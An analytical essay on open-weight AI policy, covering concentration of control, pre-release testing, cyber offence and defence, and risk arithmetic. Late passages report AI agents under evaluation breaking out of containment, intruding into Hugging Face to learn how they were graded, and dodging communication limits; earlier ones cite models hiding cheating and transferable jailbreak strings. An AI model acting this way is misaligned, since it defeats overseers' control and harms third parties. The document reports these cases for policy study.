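Barak accepts this problem although he wants power to be dispersed. In the 1970s, hobbyists who disliked the big machines made by companies such as IBM could hope for small, cheap computers, and the personal computer soon arrived. AI has gone the other way, because developers have mostly made models more intelligent by using more computation, data and electricity. He fears that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in AI itself, could be the "default path". People would have to choose a different one deliberately, through their institutions and laws.

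Defenders of an open design space can reasonably reply that nobody has shown that the most capable systems will always need enormous data centres. There may be an architecture that learns as well with a thousandth of the computation, and a small company is perhaps more likely to look for it than a large one that has already paid for its data centres. A rule that made unusual designs hard to license would protect the large companies from the only competitor that could threaten their position.

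But a cheaper design would not stay with the company that found it. If it still improved with more computation, the largest companies could copy it and run it at a thousand times the scale. The discovery would widen access by letting many more people build what is now a frontier model, but the frontier would move further out of their reach. Control would spread lastingly only if extra computation stopped improving systems much.

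### Spreading access through open weights

Most people who have full access to a capable model today downloaded one that somebody else paid to build. Alex Gladstein's Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) explains why this matters to dissidents. Someone who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends those plans to a company. A government can demand the records, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. Closed models also usually require a payment card from an acceptable bank, which excludes billions of people. Running a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids both problems.

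Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of activists in the past year. The activists have used them to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when a government shuts down the internet. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need, and that running good AI on one's own device is still at an early stage. Dissidents who can download a large model may therefore lack the hardware to run it.

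Open-weight models stay fairly close to the frontier. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander puts the gap at about six months and thinks it has stayed near that for several years. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months. Six months is short by the standards of most technologies, but it might not be short if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the leader would then do more in six months than it used to do in several years.

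The supply of open weights also depends on a few organisations. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Companies publish weights when it suits their business. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published by the law and economics site Truth on the Market, explains that they usually do so to increase demand for another product that they sell. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that run the models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been a prominent supporter of open weights. When Huang briefly left the company in November 2026, people in the industry worried that American support for open weights would weaken. Open weights are not a very secure way to disperse control if one resignation can threaten that support.

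These facts suggest that spreading access may take more law rather than less. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold proposed to Amodei a law requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish the model's weights. Gold expects this to slow the race, presumably because a company gains less from a model that its rivals can download on the day of release. But the law would not cover internal models, so a company could keep its best model private for its own research and sell only what that model helped to make.

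Gold's proposal regulates the release of AI systems but does not restrict which systems may be built, so a supporter of the strong openness thesis could accept it. Yet it considerably restricts what developers may do. Anyone who supports it as a way to disperse control has given up the idea that control spreads when governments leave developers alone.

### Limits that apply to the frontier first

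Some restrictions would reduce the concentration of control. If nobody may build a system above a certain level of capability, the rule first stops the companies closest to that level, while everyone else can carry on and catch up. Letting a few of the strongest companies continue under licence has the opposite effect.

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues for this kind of limit. danielms sees the main danger as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can control them. On this view, open-weight models are not about to do this, because they are not capable enough, they cannot work alone for long enough, and their users lack the computing power. The models inside the leading companies are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is probably widening. danielms concludes that governments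 should stop frontier development, and that they can do so without banning open-weight models or data centres.

danielms discloses a job at a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a reason to want them left alone. The argument still works against Howard. He assumed that somebody would always have the strongest model and that regulation would decide who. A ban that applied to everyone would leave no such model to fight over, at least in the countries that enforced it.

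The exemption for open weights could not last indefinitely. If frontier development stopped today and open-weight developers kept their present pace, they would reach the limit in about six months, though they might take longer because they learn a good deal from the leaders' work. The limit would then have to apply to them too, and the government would have many more developers to watch. A pause that lasted beyond that point would become the broad restriction that danielms hopes to avoid.

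How much a restriction concentrates control also depends on its design. The Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban would bind everyone equally, but the charters it would require for other powerful systems could favour whoever got one first. An exception for the armed forces would be worse, because it would leave the strongest AI with the organisation best placed to misuse it. Any limit would also have to be enforced, and Howard thinks this would take surveillance of all the world's computers, since people could train a model together on their gaming machines. Frontier training on home computers looks far-fetched, given that companies now use data centres for it. But if training became cheap enough, he would be right, and the limit would give governments a great deal of power over everybody's computers.

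### Dispersal and the speed of the race

The argument so far omits a drawback of spreading control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that openness in AI development makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, but also makes the race between developers closer. If everyone knows the same methods, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front.

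A close race makes it hard for a developer to pause for safety work. Bostrom's example is a developer that has finished a very powerful system but needs another six months to make it controllable. With a year's lead, it can do the work and still be first, but with a month's lead, it has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and letting someone less careful overtake it. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower or less capable, since a developer in a close race would then fall behind. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without making its system safe.

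In this example, the six months by which open-weight models trail the frontier would be barely enough for a pause. The leading companies are probably less than six months apart, so open weights may not be what prevents a pause now. Open weights would become the obstacle if those companies agreed to stop together.

Bostrom doubted that dispersal would reliably produce a balance between AI systems. Open development encourages people to build on the same code, so there could be more developers but less variety among their systems, and one fault could affect them all. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's point about shared flaws, which depends on more developers producing more kinds of model. But Bostrom also thought developers would have less reason to hurry if they trusted that everyone would share the benefits whoever won. On balance he judged that closer competition would increase the risk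 of a permanent catastrophe, though he called the analysis tentative and thought outside researchers might improve safety if they could study the systems.

He was writing mainly about developers who publish their methods and code. An open design space does not require anyone to publish, so it would shorten the leader's lead less than full openness would, but it would also spread control less. A policy that spreads control more will usually also shorten the lead more, and anyone who relies on the first effect has to accept the second.

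Some people would prefer to help a careful company get far ahead. Buterin criticizes a version of this plan that he attributes to Scott Alexander, in which companies that care about safety would widen their lead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and work on safety until just before the others caught up. He objects that this is in practice the same as a nationalist plan to build powerful AI before the enemy does. Both groups say they are the good ones and must win. He argues that a good plan should work better for people who are right than for people who merely think they are, and that a race to get ahead rewards both equally.

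His objection does not remove the problem Bostrom described, since in a world of well-matched rivals there would still be nobody who could safely stop. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a forum post written as a deliberately one-sided warning against a single dominant project, also concedes that decentralised developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. A regulator could get around this by imposing the pause on all of them at once. No company would then need a large lead to stop safely, or have to trust its rivals' good intentions. But the regulator would need the power to halt a training run because of what the system might become, which is the power that proponents of the openness argument would deny it.

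## The argument that open access strengthens scrutiny and defence

Wider access to AI models may speed up the race between developers, but it also lets more people use the models for protection and look for faults in them. Advocates of open weights argue that outsiders can inspect a model and check what its developer says about it, that a society using many different models is less likely to see them all fail in the same way, and that defenders can have tools as good as those of attackers.

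These mechanisms support the freedom to build models only indirectly, because nobody can publish a model that the law stopped everyone from training.

### The industry letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

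The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Nvidia's Jensen Huang with leading the effort, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic declined. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

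The signatories appealed to all three mechanisms, arguing that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Besides Nvidia, Forlini points to companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models and would get cheaper models. This financial interest is a reason to check the signatories' safety claims, for which the letter offers little evidence beyond a comparison with open-source software.

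### What outsiders have learned from downloadable models

Scrutiny improves safety if outsiders have the skill and computing power to study a model, if they find things its developer would have missed or hidden, and if somebody acts on what they find. Research on emergent misalignment shows how much of this depends on having the model's weights.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o was a closed model, which the researchers trained through a paid OpenAI service. They also found a weaker effect in open-weight models.

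Explaining the effect required more access. Later that year Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models with as few as 500 million weights, small enough for almost any laboratory to study. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the malicious answers, and removing that pattern largely stopped the answers. They could not have done this through OpenAI's service, which returned text but did not expose the internal activity. But OpenAI's own researchers did similar work on GPT-4o, so the effect could be explained without publishing the weights.

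| Access to a model | What a researcher can do | A finding that this access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Asking it questions | Compare answers and any visible reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention hints that changed its answers |
| Training it through the company's service | Change its behaviour without seeing the weights | GPT-4o became malicious after training on insecure code |
| Downloading the weights | Retrain it freely and examine its internal activity | An internal pattern accompanies the malicious answers |
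| Working inside the company | Watch behaviour change during the company's own training runs | A penalty on a model's written reasoning led it to hide its cheating |

Downloaded weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later. Companies change and retire closed models, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its newest model worldwide, which would have interrupted any outside study of it.

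Open weights do little to help outsiders examine the models that may matter most, because a laboratory usually has not released its strongest system. Some open models are also hard to examine because of their size. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 744 billion weights, according to Resilient Cyber. At one byte per weight, it needs about 744 gigabytes of memory just to load, more than 20 times what a good home graphics card has.

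A government could instead require companies to let approved researchers work with closed weights. Researchers could then study the strongest models without anyone having to publish them. The drawback is that these researchers would need approval, unlike people who download an open model, and the company or agency that grants it may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

### The comparison with open-source software

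Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software such as Linux, whose code anyone may read and correct. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt (2026) that publishing code has led people to fix flaws faster, despite opponents' past warnings that it would help attackers find them. He added that secret software can stay vulnerable for much longer.

The comparison holds in that many people can examine both, but this does not ensure that anyone does. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used open-source encryption library, went unreported for about two years until 2014.

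But weights are much harder to read than code. A programmer can find the line that checks a password and see that it is wrong, but no line in a model's billions of numbers corresponds to refusing to help with a crime. Interpretability researchers can so far explain only parts of how a model works. Most outsiders therefore test an open-weight model much as they would a closed one, by giving it tasks and looking at the results. Developers also often publish weights without the training data, so outsiders cannot check what the model learned from.

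Repair differs even more. When a programmer fixes a flaw in Linux, users install the new version to protect themselves, and anyone who keeps the old one mostly harms their own security. If a model's flaw is that it will help with a cyberattack, the people who want to exploit it are the ones running it. They will keep the old copy even if the developer publishes a safer version, and the developer cannot make them switch.

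The software comparison therefore works well for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as a hidden instruction to leak their data, because users want those faults repaired and will install the repair. The comparison works badly for dangerous abilities. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), which draws lessons from open-source software, concludes that open weights do not solve every accountability problem.

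### When different models fail together

Having many AI models protects society only if they differ in the ways that matter and people use a range of them. Computer scientists call the opposite algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared system can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it. Suppose two employers hire in turn from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second employer takes the next applicant on the same list, and a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated is not assessed again. Employers who use their own judgement make more mistakes, but different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two employers can make worse hires overall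 when both use the more accurate algorithm, even though each has reason to adopt it.

The employers each act sensibly and use the same algorithm, though nobody forces them to. This weakens the case for expecting variety when developers and users are left alone.

Having many developers may not produce enough variety either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

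Attacks also carry over between models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to generate strings of characters that made chatbots ignore their safety rules. The strings also worked on closed chatbots that the researchers could only query, though much less often on Anthropic's Claude. Open weights had exposed a weakness in closed models, which supports the case for scrutiny, but many supposedly different models shared that weakness.

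When models check another model's actions, adding a second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same dangerous actions as the first. If each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second misses 60% of the actions the first misses, together they miss 6%.

The signatories of the July letter also defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation makes good models cheaper, so there may be more of them, but a model trained on another's answers could well learn its mistakes. Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that having many models may keep everyone from thinking the same way. That is plausible if developers start from different data and methods, but much less so if they all distil the same two or three leading models.

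A variety of models increases the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that lacks an effective safeguard. If each of ten unrelated models has a 5% chance of lacking it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best case for giving defenders open weights comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure, stole credentials and spread between its computers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so no stolen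 credentials had to leave the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Fortune (2026) reported that the closed models that refused much of this work were Anthropic's and that the attacking models were OpenAI's, including one not yet released. Open weights helped only the defender here. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models. Providers could have prevented the refusals by approving security teams in advance, but the credentials would still have left the company.

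Criminals can use the same model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a capable open-weight model worries him more than Anthropic's restricted Mythos, because people can run the open model privately and without guardrails to manage teams of hacking agents.

A simple calculation shows why equal tools need not give equal results. Suppose a program contains one flaw. A defender finds it at an average rate of *d* per month and an attacker at a rate of *a*, and after finding it the defender needs *T* months to write and install a fix. If both search at random, the attacker gets in before the fix with probability

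1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*aT*).

The fraction is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first, and the exponential is the chance that the attacker then fails to find it before the defender fixes it. In the table, each side would take an average of 12 months to find the flaw without AI and 1.2 months with it.

| Who has AI | Time to fix and install | Chance that the attacker gets in first |
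|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 month | 54% |
| Both sides, from the same day | 1 month | 78% |
| Both sides, from the same day | 3 days | 54% |
| The defender two weeks before the attacker | 1 month | 69% |
| The defender four months before the attacker | 1 month | 19% |

When AI speeds up both searches tenfold, the defender does worse because repairs still take a month. If repairs also speed up tenfold, the defender is back where it began. A long head start helps the defender far more. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out some advantages of a real defender, such as the chance to search a program before selling it. But the calculation shows that the claim about defence depends on how fast people can make repairs, which has little to do with who may download a model.

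### Amodei's reply and the dispute over testing

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

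He disagreed with the signatories that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where defence against a new virus takes years at best. In the calculation, this makes *T* so long that the exponential is close to zero and the attacker nearly always wins.

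Amodei repeated his call for mandatory tests before release instead of a ban. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to pass them, but less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. People could then learn from the tests whether open models are more dangerous, instead of assuming the answer. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because doing so was in its own interest.

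Masnick replied that Amodei opposed a ban in name while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. He objected most to Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation, arguing that tests would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. He also expected mandatory testing to turn into box-ticking that only the largest companies could afford. Two weeks before Amodei's post, while the White House was discussing government review of models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that such a review would end in a ban or an indefinite delay for the most capable open models.

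The same test can have very different effects on open and closed models. Suppose a model is very good at hacking but has been trained to refuse to help criminals. If the company runs it behind filters and can close suspicious accounts, the model might pass. If the company wants to publish the weights, testers have to assume that somebody will train the refusals away, which Hedlin notes is often easy. The model would then fail because of its abilities alone, however well it had been trained to refuse.

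Developers could avoid this if they had safeguards that survived retraining. Some are trying to leave harmful material out of the training data or to make models resist tampering. But a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attack, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Until one does, Amodei's rule would in effect ban publishing any model above the danger line, though it would still let developers build any system and publish the weights of models below the line.

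Delay could also do harm below the line. Sacks warned of long queues for approval at what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. A queue matters more to developers of open models if officials find those models harder to judge, as Lambert expects.

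Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to testing before release for a different reason. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she warns that companies' commercial incentives would pressure testers to rush. She would assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not it plans to release them. This would also cover misuse and theft inside the company. Open-weight models would still need some check before release, because no one can stop them from spreading afterwards.

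### Resilience and defensive acceleration

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who argued against licensing in 2023, developed a broader alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, with resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when someone does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience starts from the limited information a model has about its user. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and the text may be identical. The company that runs the email service can see far more, for instance that one account has sent the same message to 10,000 strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong in email services, browsers, banks and other places where attacks arrive. They also argue that non-proliferation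 is brittle, because a government that relies on nobody having a certain model may have few other defences if somebody gets it.

Much of this argument depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That would give people time to build defences. But slow adoption can also weaken defence, since a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to replace vulnerable software. Resilience also requires society to survive the first attack well enough to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that people who expect superintelligence soon will favour quite different policies.

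In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include better vaccines and air filtration against disease, secure software, and cryptography. In the calculation above, software with fewer flaws would lower *a*, and a quicker vaccine would shorten *T*. Buterin hopes that a world where defence is easy will need less central control, because people can protect themselves without a powerful state.

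None of this requires open access to the most dangerous models. A government could pay for air filters in every school and still forbid anyone to publish a model that helps to design viruses. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to gain time to prepare. In his view, then, restriction and resilience can support each other. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel likewise combine preparedness with technical safeguards and new standards.

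### Early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to give defenders the head start that makes such a difference in the table. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, vetted organisations get early use of Anthropic's cyber models to find and fix security flaws, while Anthropic keeps the weights. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer give defenders a head start, because everyone has the model.

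Developers of open models can still give selected users access before they publish the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai gave selected security partners its new model GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the invented example, a two-week delay lowers the attacker's chance only from 78% to 69%.

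Glasswing could give defenders a longer head start, but other developers limit how long it lasts. Open-weight models' cyber capabilities lag by four to seven months, so defenders with early access have roughly that long before attackers can download a similar model, and less if a closed rival sells one sooner. Staged access therefore works best if defenders quickly fix the flaws they find, and if Anthropic gives access to the organisations whose software most people depend on.

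Restricted access can fail in other ways. Lambert points out that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos without permission during its most limited private test. Keeping the weights closed had not prevented this, but Anthropic could at least shut the group out again, which Z.ai could not do to someone who had downloaded its model.

Defenders can lose access as suddenly as intruders can. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Enforcing this on a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Roughly 100 security leaders signed a letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". In The Next Web's view, Anthropic's own protest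 made the same argument as the open-weights letter, that restricting a capable model mainly hurts people who follow the rules. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could withdraw, which is compatible with refusing to publish the weights.

A sensible defender would probably want early access to the strongest closed model to search for flaws, and a slightly weaker open model in reserve in case a provider's filter or a government blocks the closed one.

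### Staged disclosure of flaws in open-source software

People can share knowledge of a flaw in stages, just as they can release a model in stages. In a hypothetical example, security researchers use a company-hosted closed model to audit an open-source programming language that millions of websites run on, and they find a critical flaw.

The code is public, so the researchers can read it without asking anyone, which fits the old argument that many readers find more flaws. The example gives less support to open weights, because broad access to a hosted model was enough.

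The researchers can tell the language's developers first, so that a fix is ready when the public hears of the flaw. A leak would give the developers less time. Even without a leak, publishing the fix lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI makes that comparison faster. Millions of websites then stay vulnerable until their owners install the fix, and many small sites have nobody watching for one. A government could pay for automatic updates and for maintenance of neglected software, whatever it decided about open weights.

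## The objection that some systems are dangerous whoever builds them

Giving everyone the same tools works as a defence only if people can stop most attacks. The main objection to an open design space concerns systems that could cause harm people cannot stop. Suppose that some systems in that space would let a single holder, meaning any person or organisation that can run the system without somebody else's permission, cause mass harm. Suppose also that many people would get such a system if the law allowed it, and that nobody could reliably stop the harm once it began. Then the good intentions of most holders would not protect anyone from the few who are malicious or careless.

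The objection fails if any of these conditions is false. If two companies can afford to train a system and neither publishes it, the system has only two holders, even if many customers use it through a website. Many people may hold a system that writes convincing fraudulent emails, but banks can block payments and refund victims, so no single holder can do mass harm with it.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

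If each of *n* holders has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, by misuse or by error, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an invented *p* of 1%, this comes to about 5% for five holders and 63% for a hundred. The table adds two variations.

| Holders | Independent, 1% each | Chances correlated | Defence stops nine in ten |
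|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |

In the correlated case, there is a 10% chance that systems of this kind are dangerous. If they are, each holder has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise they are harmless. A single holder still poses a 1% risk, but the total risk can never exceed 10%. The correlation makes little difference to the total with five holders, but a large difference with a hundred. It also makes testing valuable, because a good test of one system would show whether all of them are dangerous.

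Better defence lowers the risk from each holder, but if it stops nine catastrophes in ten, a tenfold increase in the number of holders brings the total risk back to where it was. For the total risk to stay at 5%, each holder could pose a risk of about 1 in 2,000 if there were a hundred of them, but only about 1 in 20 million if there were a million.

Real holders also differ from each other. If ten out of 10,000 holders would attempt mass harm, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Vetting that kept out nine of the ten would lower it to 10%, and nearly 10,000 people would still have the system. Who the holders are can therefore matter more than how many there are, so a government could reduce the danger without limiting the system to two or three companies.

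### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* puts the worry in a more general form. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials, a few people would have done so, and Bostrom doubts that cities could have survived.

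Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He does not claim to know that this is true. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

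It is hard to test the claim that the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A long run of harmless draws is weak evidence against the claim, because people who had drawn a black ball might not be around to count. That run also gives no reason to think that AI is a black ball. The urn is misleading too, because it gives each technology a fixed colour, while later inventions can change how dangerous an earlier one is. A new virus that would devastate the world today might be manageable if laboratories learned to produce a vaccine within weeks.

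Bostrom's remedies are frightening too. He thinks a civilisation might need extremely effective preventive policing to protect itself against weapons that anyone could make, and he describes a version in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them. He recognises that a government with such powers could become a tyranny. Supporters of an open design space can reasonably distrust anybody who invokes a black ball to justify such powers. But if regulators may not stop people from building or obtaining a devastating system, one of the few protections left is to watch how everybody uses it. As long as dangerous systems need large data centres, inspecting the owners of those centres would intrude on far fewer people.

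### The unilateralist's curse

Holders who want only good outcomes can still cause a disaster together. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several people can each take a step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will take it if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Because only one of them has to act, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group.

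For example, publishing might do a net harm of 1 unit, while each person's estimate of the net benefit has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good. With five people, the chance that somebody publishes is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If the five voted and followed the majority, the chance would be 3%. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to the group to some degree, for instance by voting, sharing what they know, or acting only when their own estimate is well above zero.

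AI model releases partly follow this pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release widely. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar skills. The more permissive developer determined what the public could download. This does not show that Z.ai was wrong, and defenders had gained four months to prepare.

The argument assumes that people make independent errors and share a goal. The curse is weaker when developers read the same test results, because they will make similar errors, and stronger when they profit from publishing, because they will lean towards thinking it safe. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If publishing would do 1 unit of good and any one of five officials can veto it, they will block it 58% of the time. A licensing system with many vetoes would therefore block too much, which is a good reason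 to let officials decide together.

### Harm without a malicious holder

Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm, but loss of control can happen to conscientious, well-meaning people, because it means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those running it.

No human carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to get around restrictions on communicating, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software.

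*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation of such incidents. It argues that they happened because the companies had built faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them, and that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented the failures. If so, better containment would do more good than a limit on what companies may build. But OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any other developer, and it still did not contain its agents. If a hundred organisations ran equally capable agents, some would probably be more careless than OpenAI.

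The risk of misuse depends on how many people can run a model without supervision, while the risk of losing control depends on how many organisations train or run highly autonomous systems, and how often. Keeping a model's weights secret greatly reduces how many people can run it unsupervised, but has no effect on what happens during a company's own tests. If even a careful developer would probably fail to control a system, it would be too dangerous for even one organisation to have.

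### Comparing a system with what people already have

The dangerous-capability objection can be limited to marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists. Without some limit, it would also apply to libraries and search engines, since a few of their many users want to do harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues explained how to assess marginal risk for open-weight models. An analyst first names a specific threat and establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then asks what open models add and how easily defences could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the research available at the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk.

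In cybersecurity, how much danger a new model adds depends on the attacker. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. AI has also been good at deceiving people for several years, yet attackers have not completely changed how they work. A new model therefore adds little to what the best teams can do, but it may help unskilled people much more, and there are more of them.

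A regulator that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a growing danger. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk multiply it by 2.6, although none of them looks important. The second developer to publish also escapes blame under this comparison, because an equally capable model adds little risk once people have downloaded the first. A regulator could avoid both problems by measuring from a fixed date, such as the last year in which no public model had the ability in question.

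### How well GLM-5.3 can attack computers

GLM-5.3 made it possible to study a capability that one company had restricted and another had published. Five researchers working for Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 29 September 2026). An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for instance to take over a computer.

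One of their tests was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

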